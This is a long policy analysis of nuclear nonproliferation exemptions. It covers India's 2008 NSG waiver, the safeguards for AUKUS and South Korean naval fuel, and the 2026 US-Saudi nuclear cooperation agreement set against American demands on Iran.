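India has little uranium of its own, and before the waiver it had to divide it between power stations and plutonium production for weapons. Fuel was so short that some reactors ran below capacity. The waiver allows India to import fuel only for plants under safeguards, but those plants then no longer need Indian uranium, so the military programme can use it. In a 2005 newspaper article, K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, advised classifying as many reactors as possible as civilian so that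 India could save its own uranium for weapons.

Kerr notes that NPT negotiators already knew in the 1960s that a country outside the treaty could import fuel for its power stations and keep its own uranium for bombs. Congress was not very concerned at the time because it wanted to keep supplying Japan and West Germany, which had not yet joined the treaty.

Imports removed a limit on how much weapons material India could make, but it is much less certain that India made more as a result. India publishes no figures for its stocks of this material, and it refused to stop producing it as part of the deal. Ghoshroy gives estimates for 2016 of 110 to 120 Indian warheads and 110 to 130 Pakistani ones. Pakistan had reached a similar number without a waiver, so growth in India's arsenal does not show that imported uranium caused it.

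In August 2007 the authority in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons warned that the deal would let India produce large quantities of weapons material. Pakistan expanded its own plutonium production and hardened its opposition to talks on a treaty to ban such production worldwide. Squassoni thinks the deal accelerated the expansion. The deal can hardly have prompted all of it, because Pakistan's second plutonium reactor at Khushab seemed to be running by March 2010, and reactors take years to build. Pakistan had also complained for more than a decade that a production ban would lock in India's larger stocks, and the waiver strengthened that argument.

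India's main rival reacted first, and it reacted to what India might now be able to build. This is what one would expect if states hold back because their rivals do.

### The members of the NPT

No state has left the NPT since the waiver, and the number of countries with an Additional Protocol in force has risen from fewer than 90 in 2008 to 146. The general revolt that some of the more alarmed critics seemed to expect has not happened, though the waiver may have influenced the few countries that still refuse the protocol.

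Squassoni reports that at the treaty's 2010 review conference, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 118 mostly developing countries, complained that a state outside the treaty now enjoyed more benefits than states inside it. The group wanted the final document to require full safeguards for "existing or new" supply arrangements. American diplomats argued against the word "existing" because it would have covered India, and the final text mentioned only new arrangements. The United States had created the NSG and led other suppliers towards requiring full safeguards, but it was now negotiating to narrow that requirement.

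The same members also secured a provision that governments should respect each country's choices about nuclear fuel. That made it harder to ask states to give up enrichment. However, developing countries had been defending their right to make those choices since the NSG was founded, and the conference did agree on a final document, unlike the reviews before and after it.

The defenders' claim that India would become an asset to the regime has also proved only partly true. India has not tested a weapon since 1998, but it had already stopped testing ten years before the NSG voted. Squassoni judged in 2010 that India's behaviour had neither improved nor worsened. Warburg thinks the opening to India was right but the deal was a net loss for nonproliferation, because Washington accepted poor terms when it could have held out for better ones.

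### Where the suppliers refused

In June 2011, after the waiver, NSG members agreed on stricter conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. As World Politics Review explains in *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*, the old guidelines had asked exporters only to "exercise restraint". Under the new ones, a buyer must belong to the NPT and apply an Additional Protocol or a comparable arrangement. India could not meet the first condition, and its press and opposition parties accused the NSG of taking back part of the waiver.

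The 2008 waiver left sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology subject to the NSG's guidelines, so the group did not formally break a commitment to India when it tightened those guidelines in 2011. It had also been discussing tighter rules since the Khan network came to light, so the 2011 change is weak evidence of a backlash against India. But the members did not write a second exception for India, though they could have.

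The Nuclear Suppliers Group has also declined to admit India. At a meeting in Seoul in June 2016, the group took no decision on India's application and agreed only to continue discussing how states outside the NPT might take part, according to World Nuclear News in *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). India was still seeking support for its bid in June 2026, when Slovakia reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to it, as the Tribune reported in *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* (2026).

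India can already buy what it needs, but membership in the NSG would still matter because the group works by consensus, so India could block a waiver for Pakistan or Pakistan's own admission. China has been the main obstacle. It wants India to join the NPT first, a principled position that also serves its partner, Pakistan. Switzerland and Austria also had doubts, according to *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest* in The News International. Their doubts are better evidence that some governments still value the rule, because neither country is allied with Pakistan. The newspaper adds that Washington had less leverage in 2016 than in 2008, so the earlier consent may have reflected pressure more than agreement.

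### Published criteria or one named state

Some governments, reportedly including China, had wanted the NSG to state general conditions in 2008 instead of naming India. Israel, which also remains outside the NPT, circulated a paper in March 2007 proposing criteria that would have let it and India buy reactors.

An advantage of general criteria is that an excluded government can see what it would have to do to qualify, and the group can defend its decisions without referring to friendly relations between states. If the criteria had included signing the nuclear test ban and ending production of weapons material, the NSG could also have asked more of India. Squassoni argued after the vote that these two steps would still bring India into the mainstream.

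The argument for exempting India by name, rather than setting general criteria, was that it limited the damage to the original condition. Each additional state that qualified would have weakened that condition further, and criteria loose enough for India might have admitted Israel at once and Pakistan later. The Bush administration stressed India's good export record to distinguish it from Pakistan, and did not want to publish criteria that a Pakistani government might try to meet. Perkovich (2010), in *Global Implications of the U.S.-India Deal*, argued that all 45 suppliers shared responsibility for the exemption and should work together to keep it from becoming a dangerous precedent.

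In practice, exempting a named country and setting general criteria overlap. The criteria Israel proposed suited Israel, and although the 2011 enrichment rules do not name India, Indians immediately saw that the rules applied to India. So few countries are outside the NPT that anyone drafting a criterion knows which of them will meet it. Criteria help only if they require something the favoured state has not already done, and if the group would also accept a rival's partner that met them.

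The dispute over membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group is also about whether to judge states by their treaty status or their conduct. The group's membership guidelines refer to the NPT or an equivalent treaty, and India's supporters want it to judge India's conduct instead. Pakistan wants any new test to be open to it as well. A test of conduct alone would favor India because of A. Q. Khan's sales of Pakistani nuclear technology, so Pakistan would do better under a test based on future commitments.

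### New American trade and Pakistan's objections

American companies gained little from the waiver for a long time. In 2010 India passed a law that could make suppliers pay for a nuclear accident, a sensitive subject there since the chemical disaster at Bhopal in 1984. Russian and French state-owned firms signed reactor contracts, but by 2016 no American firm had sold India a reactor. Indian nuclear capacity reached only 4.8 gigawatts that year, although the government had projected 20 by 2020.

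India replaced the liability law in December 2025 with the SHANTI Act, which also opened nuclear power to private companies. The opposition Congress party, whose own government had negotiated the 2008 deal, accused Prime Minister Narendra Modi of rushing the law through to placate Washington. In 2026 Maria Korsnick, head of the main American nuclear industry association, led a delegation of 20 to India and called the country a "perfect partner", according to ETV Bharat's *Strong Supply Chains, Talent Make India Perfect Partner For US* (2026). India now has 8.78 gigawatts of nuclear capacity and wants 100 by 2047. In *Back in Play*, CSIS welcomes the new law but warns that renewable power with storage is still cheaper than new reactors in most cases.

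The United States has also authorised the American company Holtec to develop small reactors jointly with Indian firms. CISS objects that such reactors could help India build nuclear-powered naval vessels, and that each new favour for India will lead other states to ask for the same. Indian governments see the trade as overdue recognition of a good record. Singh (2008) welcomed the waiver as the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

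India's civil plants are under inspection, so CISS goes too far when it says that India does not comply with safeguards. Its concern about military use is more serious. Inspectors account for nuclear material, but as Kerr points out, nothing stops Indian engineers from applying what they learn at a civil plant to a military one. Pakistan's own position is awkward because it buys Chinese reactors that the NSG never approved, but it has consistently asked since 2006 for the terms India received.

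## Submarine fuel and the safeguards clause used by Australia

In September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership that is to supply Australia with at least eight nuclear-powered submarines. Australia does not need a waiver like the one granted in 2008, which released one named country from a condition of sale, because the standard safeguards agreement has provided for nuclear-powered submarines since the early 1970s. No country has yet completed the agreement's procedure for them, so the terms Australia obtains could become the model for later cases.

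### How paragraph 14 works

When governments negotiated the NPT in the late 1960s, some without nuclear weapons wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered submarines, so the treaty limits safeguards to peaceful activities. Paragraph 14 of the model safeguards agreement, which appears as Article 14 in Australia's own, sets out how a state can withdraw material from routine inspection for a permitted military use. *The Australia-UK-U.S. Submarine Deal* (Rockwood, 2021) and *IAEA Safeguards, the Naval "Loophole" and the AUKUS Proposal* (Carlson, 2021) explain the procedure. Rockwood spent 28 years at the IAEA, and Carlson has worked on safeguards for the Australian government.

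1. The state tells the IAEA what it intends and makes clear that the material will not go into weapons.
2. Before it withdraws anything, the state concludes an arrangement with the agency, which identifies as far as possible the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards.
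4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

Paragraph 14's drafters tried to keep it narrow, although critics call it a loophole. They agreed that enrichment, reprocessing, transport and storage are not military in themselves, so these activities stay under safeguards even when the uranium is meant for a submarine. Rockwood also rejects the argument that a transfer from one country's military to another's is exempt from the rules altogether. The IAEA's staff rejected the same argument when it arose over Canada's plan for nuclear submarines in the 1980s. Canada raised paragraph 14 with the agency but dropped the project before the two reached any agreement.

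Under the clause, the IAEA cannot demand information that the state considers classified, and it has no say over whether the state should have the submarines. The clause does not specify whether the Board of Governors, the IAEA's 35-member governing body, must approve an arrangement. In 1978 the Director General advised that any arrangement would go to the Board, which would decide on the appropriate action. Australia, a uranium exporter, had prompted this advice because it was worried about what its customers might do.

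### What inspectors lose sight of

Carlson explains that inspectors aim to check fresh highly enriched uranium every month and irradiated highly enriched uranium every three months, so that they can catch a diversion in time. A submarine typically stays at sea for 70 to 90 days, and its owner will not want inspectors to study the reactor when the submarine returns. A government could try to use this time and secrecy to remove fuel.

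Australia's submarine fuel will be weapons-grade uranium, enriched to about 93 percent uranium-235 or higher. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of such uranium as enough for one weapon, so a thousand kilograms would be enough for 40. In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026), a former IAEA official, expects the submarine programmes of Australia, Brazil and South Korea to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards. That total combines Australia's weapons-grade fuel with low-enriched fuel for the other two countries, so it does not show how much weapons-grade uranium Australia would hold.

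Australia would find this uranium hard to reach. The reactors will arrive already containing about 30 years of fuel, and the builders will close the hull over them without a hatch. To remove the fuel, Australia would have to cut the submarine open and spend months rebuilding it, which other governments should notice. Carlson considers the risk low but not zero, and suggests checks that would reveal little about the design. Inspectors could seal the access points, use neutron detectors to confirm the fuel is still there, and visit when the submarine is in port.

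Carlson is more worried about enrichment plants. A government that wants a bomb could use submarines as its reason for building an enrichment plant, and with preparation a large plant could produce weapons-grade uranium within days. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel or make reactor fuel. Its submar
ines will use the most dangerous kind of fuel, but its programme avoids the activities Carlson considers riskiest. The precedent could do more harm than the submarines if a country with its own enrichment plant claimed terms written for sealed, imported reactors.

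### The partners' case

Australia wants eight nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons to replace six diesel ones. In Rauf's timetable, American Virginia-class submarines arrive from the early 2030s and a new British-designed class from the late 2030s.

The three governments restated their legal case in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). They argue that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that Article 14 exists so that members can use them. They add that the treaty allows one member to transfer uranium of any enrichment to another, as long as it is not for weapons and the transfer complies with the relevant safeguards. Rockwood agrees that the treaty does not prohibit naval propulsion, but she is concerned about what terms the arrangement will contain.

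The AUKUS partners promise the "highest non-proliferation standard". They say the IAEA will still be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden any nuclear activity. *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a November 2025 statement by the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, adds that this does not mean one model for every country. That makes technical sense, because a reactor that never needs new fuel requires different checks from one that does. But a high standard for Australia does little for the wider norm if the next country can say it was meant only for Australia. Rauf says the partners at first spoke of setting the standard for everyone, but retreated after China and others objected.

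The IAEA may also have to give up one of its usual findings. If a country has an Additional Protocol in force and inspectors see no sign of cheating, the agency concludes each year that all of the country's nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities". Rockwood asks how the agency could say this about a country with uranium in its warships. The partners' list of what inspectors will be able to confirm does not include this finding.

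### China's objections

China set out its case in the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025), which the IAEA circulated to its members. The document is the chair's summary of a workshop that China hosted in Vienna in April 2025. More than 80 people attended, including representatives of 33 member states, and Rauf was one of the speakers.

According to the summary, no nuclear-weapon state has previously transferred weapons-grade uranium outside safeguards to a country without nuclear weapons. Nobody has applied Article 14, so its first interpretation will affect the rights of every member of the agency. All members should therefore take part in the decision as equals, and the same rules and procedures should then apply to every country. Some participants wanted the Board to set up a working group or special committee for this purpose.

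China's procedural argument has some historical support. A committee open to all the agency's members wrote the model agreement, including paragraph 14. The summary also describes an odd change in the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms. The glossary used to state that any Article 14 arrangement would go to the Board "for prior approval", but the 2022 edition states only that the arrangement "will be reported" to the Board. The glossary has no legal force, but a suspicious government would understandably object to the new wording.

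Some workshop participants disagreed with the hosts because they thought a committee would become too politicised to be useful. Others argued that the agency's staff could settle the matter with the country concerned, as they do under other safeguards provisions. The AUKUS governments take the second view. They said in the UK government's *UK right of reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2025) that separate intergovernmental talks would undermine every state's right to deal with the agency in confidence.

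China has its own reasons to obstruct the project, since its navy might one day have to face these submarines. Its reactor sales to Pakistan, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group never approved, also undermine its credibility in calling for uniform rules. Neither fact refutes China's argument that the first arrangement will shape later ones. Its proposed remedy is weaker than that argument, because requiring every member of the agency to agree to Australia's arrangement would let any of them block it, and China would presumably do so.

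### A legal right and a choice of customers

States that Washington distrusts also have the right to invoke paragraph 14, so on paper Australia is not receiving an exemption as an ally.

The clause is of little use to a country without a naval reactor, which it can get only by spending decades on its own design or by finding a supplier. The United States and Britain have chosen to supply Australia, a close ally. This is favouritism, but governments routinely sell advanced weapons only to friendly states without breaking any rule. The transfer would amount to an allied exemption if states had come to regard the earlier absence of such transfers as a norm. There is little evidence that they had. Few countries had wanted the technology, and in the Canadian case there was a proposal for the United States to supply the fuel.

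An arrangement that favoured Australia would be a clearer exemption. Some people will argue that Australia's excellent record should earn it more flexibility. Rockwood proposes testing any draft by asking whether it would still be acceptable with different countries' names in it. Iran announced in 2012 that it intended to build nuclear-powered submarines, so the question is not purely hypothetical.

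Her test does not require identical treatment, since the IAEA already varies its inspections with a country's capabilities and record. Member states could set out such differences as conditions, which would turn paragraph 14 into a criteria-based exemption. The obvious first condition is an Additional Protocol, which Australia and South Korea would meet but Brazil would not. Rockwood expects many governments to resist, however.

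### Brazil and South Korea

Two other countries without nuclear weapons now plan nuclear-powered submarines, and both differ from Australia in ways that matter for safeguards.

| | Australia | Brazil | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in the fuel | Weapons-grade | Low-enriched, below 20% | Low-enriched, up to 20% |
| Source of the fuel | Arrives inside American or British reactors | Enriched and made in Brazil | Imported uranium, made into fuel at home |
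| Enrichment at home | Promises none | Yes | Washington supports a civil programme |
| Additional Protocol | In force | Not accepted | In force |
| First submarine | Early 2030s | 2030s | Launch in the mid-2030s |

Brazil's naval reactor programme is older than AUKUS. In 2021 Brazil was the only country without nuclear weapons that was actively working on naval reactors, and it had already given the IAEA design information about a land-based prototype. It has since asked for an arrangement under a similar clause in its own safeguards agreement. The request came after Australia's, but Brazil would have had to make it anyway before fuelling a submarine.

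South Korea's interest in nuclear-powered submarines predates AUKUS, since it commissioned a feasibility study in 2017. It lacked American consent until President Trump gave it in late October 2025. A joint fact sheet followed on 13 November. According to The Korea Times' *Untangling South Korea's quest for nuclear-powered submarines* (2025), the United States undertook in the fact sheet to work with Seoul on the project, including on "avenues to source fuel". World Nuclear News' *US affirms support for Korean uranium enrichment* reports that the United States also backed South Korean enrichment and reprocessing in the same document.

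This combination is riskier than Australia's plan in one respect because, as Carlson points out, a country with an enrichment plant could enrich imported low-enriched uranium to weapons grade. South Korea stopped a nuclear weapons programme under American pressure, and in 2004 the IAEA found that it had failed to report experiments with enrichment and plutonium. But the agency has concluded every year since 2007 that all of South Korea's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

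AUKUS therefore did not create either country's ambition, but it probably made South Korea's easier to fulfil. Once Washington had promised naval reactors to one ally without nuclear weapons, it could hardly refuse another on principle. Seoul could also follow the procedure that Australia had begun in Vienna. But other causes might have been enough by themselves. North Korea is developing submarine-launched missiles, which gives Seoul a military reason to want submarines that can pursue faster and more quietly. Trump gave his consent around the time of a state visit that also reaffirmed a trade and investment deal worth $350 billion. Seoul's plan also differs from Australia's, as it intends to design its own reactors and avoid weapons-grade fuel. Only internal American records could show whether officials in 2025 would have refused Seoul if the United States had not already agreed to help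 Australia.

The first country to obtain similar help after Australia was South Korea, another American ally, which fits the idea that exemptions tempt friends more than enemies. VOA's *미국 "IAEA-한국 핵잠 검증 협의 환영"* reports that Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, called the South Korean project the second of its kind since AUKUS began the practice. He named no Russian or Chinese equivalent, so no rival supplier seems to have offered similar help, which would be more alarming. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in 2021 that he could not exclude other countries using the precedent, and five years later he looks right. So does Carlson, who predicted that very few would try because such submarines are so complex and expensive.

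Li objects to both projects because they transfer nuclear material for a non-peaceful purpose. The objection does not apply to Brazil, which makes its own fuel, even though Carlson's analysis suggests that domestic enrichment is the greater danger. China's position therefore depends more on who supplies the uranium than on how easily the recipient could turn it into a bomb.

### Where the talks stand

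Australia and the IAEA have not finished their arrangement. *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) reported in June that the two sides had held further discussions in Australia in March and were still working out how to divide the new submarine facilities into areas where inspectors can account for nuclear material. The partners had described the talks in nearly the same words in November 2025 and March 2026, so outsiders have little evidence of progress. Meanwhile, inspectors have used their existing powers to visit sites connected with the programme and take environmental samples.

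South Korea has moved quickly through the opening steps, formally notifying the agency on 2 September 2026 and holding a first technical consultation on 8 October. A month later the agency reported that it was satisfied with Seoul's engagement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report*, which also confirms that no country has yet concluded an Article 14 arrangement. A South Korean official told reporters that Washington would not provide nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. If that is true and Washington holds to the condition, American help gives Seoul a strong reason to accept demanding checks. As of late November the two governments had not settled who would supply the fuel.

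At the Board's November meeting, China asked that all member states agree before the talks with Seoul continued. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that the United States replied that the IAEA already has the authority to negotiate. The European Union expects any final arrangement to go to the Board for "appropriate action", and the AUKUS partners use the same phrase about Australia's arrangement. The phrase dates from the 1978 advice and does not settle whether Australia could proceed if the Board objected.

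## Iran and Saudi Arabia in 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, partly to destroy its nuclear programme. On 22 July, with the war unresolved, the United States and Saudi Arabia finished signing a nuclear cooperation agreement that could one day lead to enrichment on Saudi soil. Iran and Saudi Arabia are both NPT members without nuclear weapons, so they have the same obligations under the treaty. Defenders of India and Israel could point out that those countries never joined the treaty, but that legal distinction does not separate Saudi Arabia from Iran. As of 4 December 2026, the Saudi agreement was not in force, and no result of a Senate vote on blocking it had been reported.

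### American demands on Iran

Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States and other major powers allowed it to enrich uranium up to 3.67 percent, and Iran applied the Additional Protocol as part of it. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying, as the Arms Control Association (2026), an American advocacy group, points out. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. Trump wanted a "better deal" and ordered military strikes when he failed to get one, according to the Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins 'Plan C' for nonproliferation*.

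In May 2025, before the first strikes, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff told ABC News that the United States could not allow Iran even one percent of an enrichment capability. By the summer of 2026, Trump was suggesting that Iran suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years as part of any settlement. The United Arab Emirates had gone further in 2009 by renouncing enrichment permanently, but it received American nuclear trade in return, whereas Iran was under attack.

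The Arms Control Association thinks the Additional Protocol should be a priority in any new agreement with Iran, because Iran has a history of illicit nuclear work and inspectors will struggle to account for its uranium after the bombing. Iran has long replied that it should not face restrictions that do not apply to other states without nuclear weapons. That argument became easier to make when the United States stopped asking Saudi Arabia to adopt the protocol.

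### The review conference in April and May

The NPT's members held their review conference after the war began and before the Saudi signing. Chatham House and Kimball both blame its failure largely on disputes over Iran, including whether to criticise Iran's breaches of its obligations and the attacks on its safeguarded sites. A final document needed consensus, so Iran and the United States could each block text about their own conduct.

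Leaving out either criticism would have harmed the treaty. Silence about Iran's breaches would have suggested that members can break their obligations without even a reprimand. Governments reveal where their nuclear sites are when they declare them to inspectors, and they would have had less reason to do so if the attacks on such sites had gone uncriticised. Criticising Iran alone would also have implicitly excused the attackers.

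The Saudi agreement cannot have caused this failure, since the two governments signed it about two months later. Diplomats could have roughly anticipated its terms, because the Trump administration had told Congress in November 2025 that it would not require Riyadh to accept the Additional Protocol. But the reported disputes over the final document concerned other matters.

### Enrichment in the Saudi agreement

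The United States and Saudi Arabia had negotiated for more than a decade. Earlier talks stalled because Riyadh would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both conditions. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the agreement on 20 July and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, on 22 July. Trump sent the text to Congress on 24 August.

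The agreement lasts 30 years and does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology. It sets out how the two governments could decide on enrichment later:

1. When the agreement takes effect, they begin a two-year joint study of enrichment and conversion. Conversion is the step before enrichment, which turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges process.
2. After the study, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if both governments consent in writing.
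3. Enrichment may then reach 5 percent uranium-235.
4. Going above 5 percent, up to 20 percent, requires another joint study and further American consent.

The consent requirement is standard in 123 agreements, but the detail about how Washington might give its consent is new. In *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Menton (2026) calls these concessions seemingly gratuitous for a country with such a small nuclear programme. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

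The 5 percent cap gives less protection than it appears to. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent there are 20 atoms for each one, at 20 percent there are five, and at weapons grade there is barely more than one. Most of the unwanted atoms are gone by the time uranium is enriched to 5 percent for reactor fuel. The cap still matters because inspectors can check it, and because a plant making 5 percent fuel would have to do more work or change its operation to make bomb material.

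The agreement also bars the transfer of restricted data, a category in American law that includes information about producing bomb-usable material. Nephew (2026) argues in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* that this effectively requires any American enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia to be a "black box", which Saudi staff could not open or learn to copy. The Arms Control Association warns that knowledge could still leak during the joint study or through the information a Saudi regulator would need, and that Riyadh might seize the plant if relations broke down.

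Some important terms are still secret. The administration gave Congress two confidential side letters on how the agreement will work. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study does not support an American-built plant. If the report is correct, the most worrying possibility is a plant built without the United States, because the agreement's inspections might not apply to it.

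Trump posted that there would be "no enrichment of material", but the agreement describes a "potential future pathway" to it. Wright said only that there was no near-term reason to bring enrichment to a country without a reactor. Menton also finds it hard to imagine the study recommending enrichment on commercial grounds, because most countries can buy fuel more cheaply than they can make it.

### Inspection without the Additional Protocol

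Saudi Arabia already has ordinary IAEA safeguards. Until recently it used the Small Quantities Protocol, a lighter version for countries with little or no nuclear material. The Arms Control Association says Saudi Arabia was slow to give up the protocol despite repeated IAEA requests. The new agreement adds a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out at "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate.

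The terms at those sites are fairly demanding. Saudi Arabia must describe each building and what happens in it, report relevant imports, and give the agency a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. Inspectors can go anywhere on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and can take environmental samples. Any enrichment or reprocessing under the cooperation agreement must take place on a covered site.

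The bilateral agreement is weaker at sites it does not list. If inspectors suspected that an unlisted warehouse contained centrifuges, they could ask to visit it under the Additional Protocol, but the Arms Control Association reads the bilateral agreement as giving them no right to demand access. If a visit to a covered site fails to resolve the inspectors' question, the two governments must consult the agency about next steps. Uranium mines and mills that Saudi Arabia runs alone also appear to be outside the arrangement.

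In November 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" for this agreement, and the agency's Board later approved them, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. Grossi's judgement matters because his inspectors would carry out the inspections. But he is also running for UN Secretary-General and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. He acknowledged that the protocol gives more access and said he hoped countries would adopt it.

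The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 rule on enrichment technology. Under that rule, a buyer should have an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", apply appropriate safeguards in cooperation with the IAEA. Washington could argue that the bilateral agreement satisfies the second option, especially now that the Board has approved it. However, "pending" suggests that a protocol is expected, and Riyadh has not promised one. The guidelines are not binding, and the administration's public assessment for Congress does not discuss the discrepancy.

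### Comparison with the Emirates

Critics often compare the Saudi agreement with the American "gold standard". The term originally meant giving up enrichment and reprocessing, but many in Congress also use it to include the Additional Protocol. The United Arab Emirates accepted all three conditions in 2009.

| | Demanded of Iran | Agreed with Saudi Arabia, 2026 | Agreed with the Emirates, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
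| Enrichment | None, in 2025; later a suspension of 15 to 20 years | Possible after a joint study and with American consent | Permanently renounced |
| Additional Protocol | Applied under the 2015 agreement until 2021 | Not required | Required |
| Other inspection terms | Extra monitoring under the 2015 agreement | Short-notice visits to covered sites | Ordinary safeguards |
| American pressure or reward | Sanctions and military attack | Access to American reactors and fuel | Access to American reactors and fuel |

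The missing protocol is much more unusual in American practice than Saudi Arabia's refusal to renounce enrichment. Menton counts 26 cooperation agreements in force and finds that only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the full gold standard, so the refusal is normal among American partners, though explicit preparation for American help with enrichment is not. Washington has required the protocol of new partners since the presidency of George W. Bush, and the two older exceptions, Argentina and Brazil, have their own regional inspection system. Wright appeared to confuse the two issues when he said at a press conference that only two partners had accepted the protocol.

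American law treats neither concession as an exemption. The agreement meets the nine statutory criteria on paper, so it needs no vote of approval. Omitting the protocol comes closer to an allied exemption than the other concession does, judging by what Washington has asked of other governments. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Menton said that exempting Saudi Arabia would undermine efforts to get every state to adopt the protocol. Officials replied that the additional bilateral terms more than make up for its absence.

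The Emirates can respond by asking to revise their own 2009 agreement, which permits revision if a neighbour gets more generous terms from the United States. Such a request would be unusually good evidence that the Saudi exemption had spread, because the agreement specifies this condition in advance. It would show that the Emirates wanted the same terms as their neighbour, not that they had lost faith in the NPT. In September 2026, Menton and the Arms Control Association both still described an Emirati request as a possibility. The Emirates might reasonably wait, since Saudi Arabia has so far obtained a study but no enrichment plant.

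It is harder to claim that the Saudi agreement set the precedent because Trump also dropped American opposition to South Korean enrichment in November 2025, the month he announced the Saudi framework. The South Korean plan does not involve American technology, and South Korea has an Additional Protocol. But Washington was already relaxing its position on enrichment for more than one partner, so either case, or a general belief that the American position had changed, could prompt a later request from the Emirates.

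### Whether Iran and Saudi Arabia are comparable

Members of both parties in Congress alleged a double standard. According to Responsible Statecraft, four Democrats wrote that Trump had gone to war to stop Iran from enriching uranium while preparing to give Saudi Arabia the means to enrich it, which made American policy "impossible to take seriously". WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said it made no sense to stop one Middle Eastern country from getting a weapon while encouraging another.

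In the same article Senator John Cornyn, another Republican, calls the comparison "a false equivalency". He says Iran wants a weapon and the agreement would not let Saudi Arabia build one. The two countries' records do differ. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, while the Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has violated the NPT. Stricter enforcement against Iran is not objectionably selective if it responds to that breach.

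Iranian and Saudi intentions are harder to tell apart. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment from September that Riyadh has not ruled out nuclear weapons. The Saudi threat depends on what Iran does, so preventing an Iranian bomb might also prevent a Saudi one. But the threat also means that friendship with Washington is not by itself a reason to expect Saudi restraint.

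Cornyn's argument also works better for enrichment than for inspections. A clean record could justify letting a country enrich when a violator may not, but it does not explain why that country should face fewer inspections than nearly every other American partner, most of which also have clean records. Cornyn says that the IAEA would know if Saudi Arabia were doing anything different, but the Additional Protocol was designed to provide that assurance.

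Senator John Barrasso, a Republican, warned that the agreement would make it harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said it could push Iran closer to a weapon. The Arms Control Association thinks Iran will be less willing to suspend enrichment for 15 years if Saudi Arabia might have an enrichment plant after two. Iran would also be reacting to Saudi capability, so this could happen for reasons that have little to do with fairness.

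It will be difficult to tell whether they were right. Iran resisted giving up enrichment long before July 2026, and two rounds of bombing have given it another grievance, so a refusal would prove almost nothing about the Saudi agreement. An Iranian demand for the Saudi terms specifically, such as a bilateral inspection arrangement in place of the protocol, would be better evidence. It could still be a bargaining tactic, but it could not have come from the older dispute.

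### The argument that someone else would supply Saudi Arabia

Supporters say Washington cannot decide whether Saudi Arabia enriches uranium. Amos Hochstein, who negotiated with Riyadh for the Biden administration, said in a November 2026 debate that the programme will be based on either American cooperation or someone else's (Open to Debate, *Transcript*). His debating partner, the former energy official Daniel Poneman, added that Russia now has 45 percent of the world enrichment market, which the United States once dominated. On this view, the United States would lose both the reactor sales and the influence that comes with them if it insisted on the strictest terms.

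The Middle East Institute, NUS's *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* describes nuclear agreements as a source of leverage because they bind countries together for decades. President Eisenhower used nuclear assistance to keep developing countries out of the Soviet sphere. The paper still calls the Saudi agreement a dangerous precedent. Saudi Arabia has sought reactor bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, so it has alternative suppliers for power stations.

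Saudi Arabia could buy reactors from countries other than the United States, but it is much less clear that it could get enrichment technology elsewhere. Menton notes that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in transferring this technology to clients, and that neither has supplied it to Saudi Arabia. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole lifetime, and a customer with its own enrichment plant would need less of that fuel. Both countries also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, although China's reactor sales to Pakistan show that membership does not guarantee restraint. Competition is therefore a better argument for selling American reactors than for the terms on enrichment.

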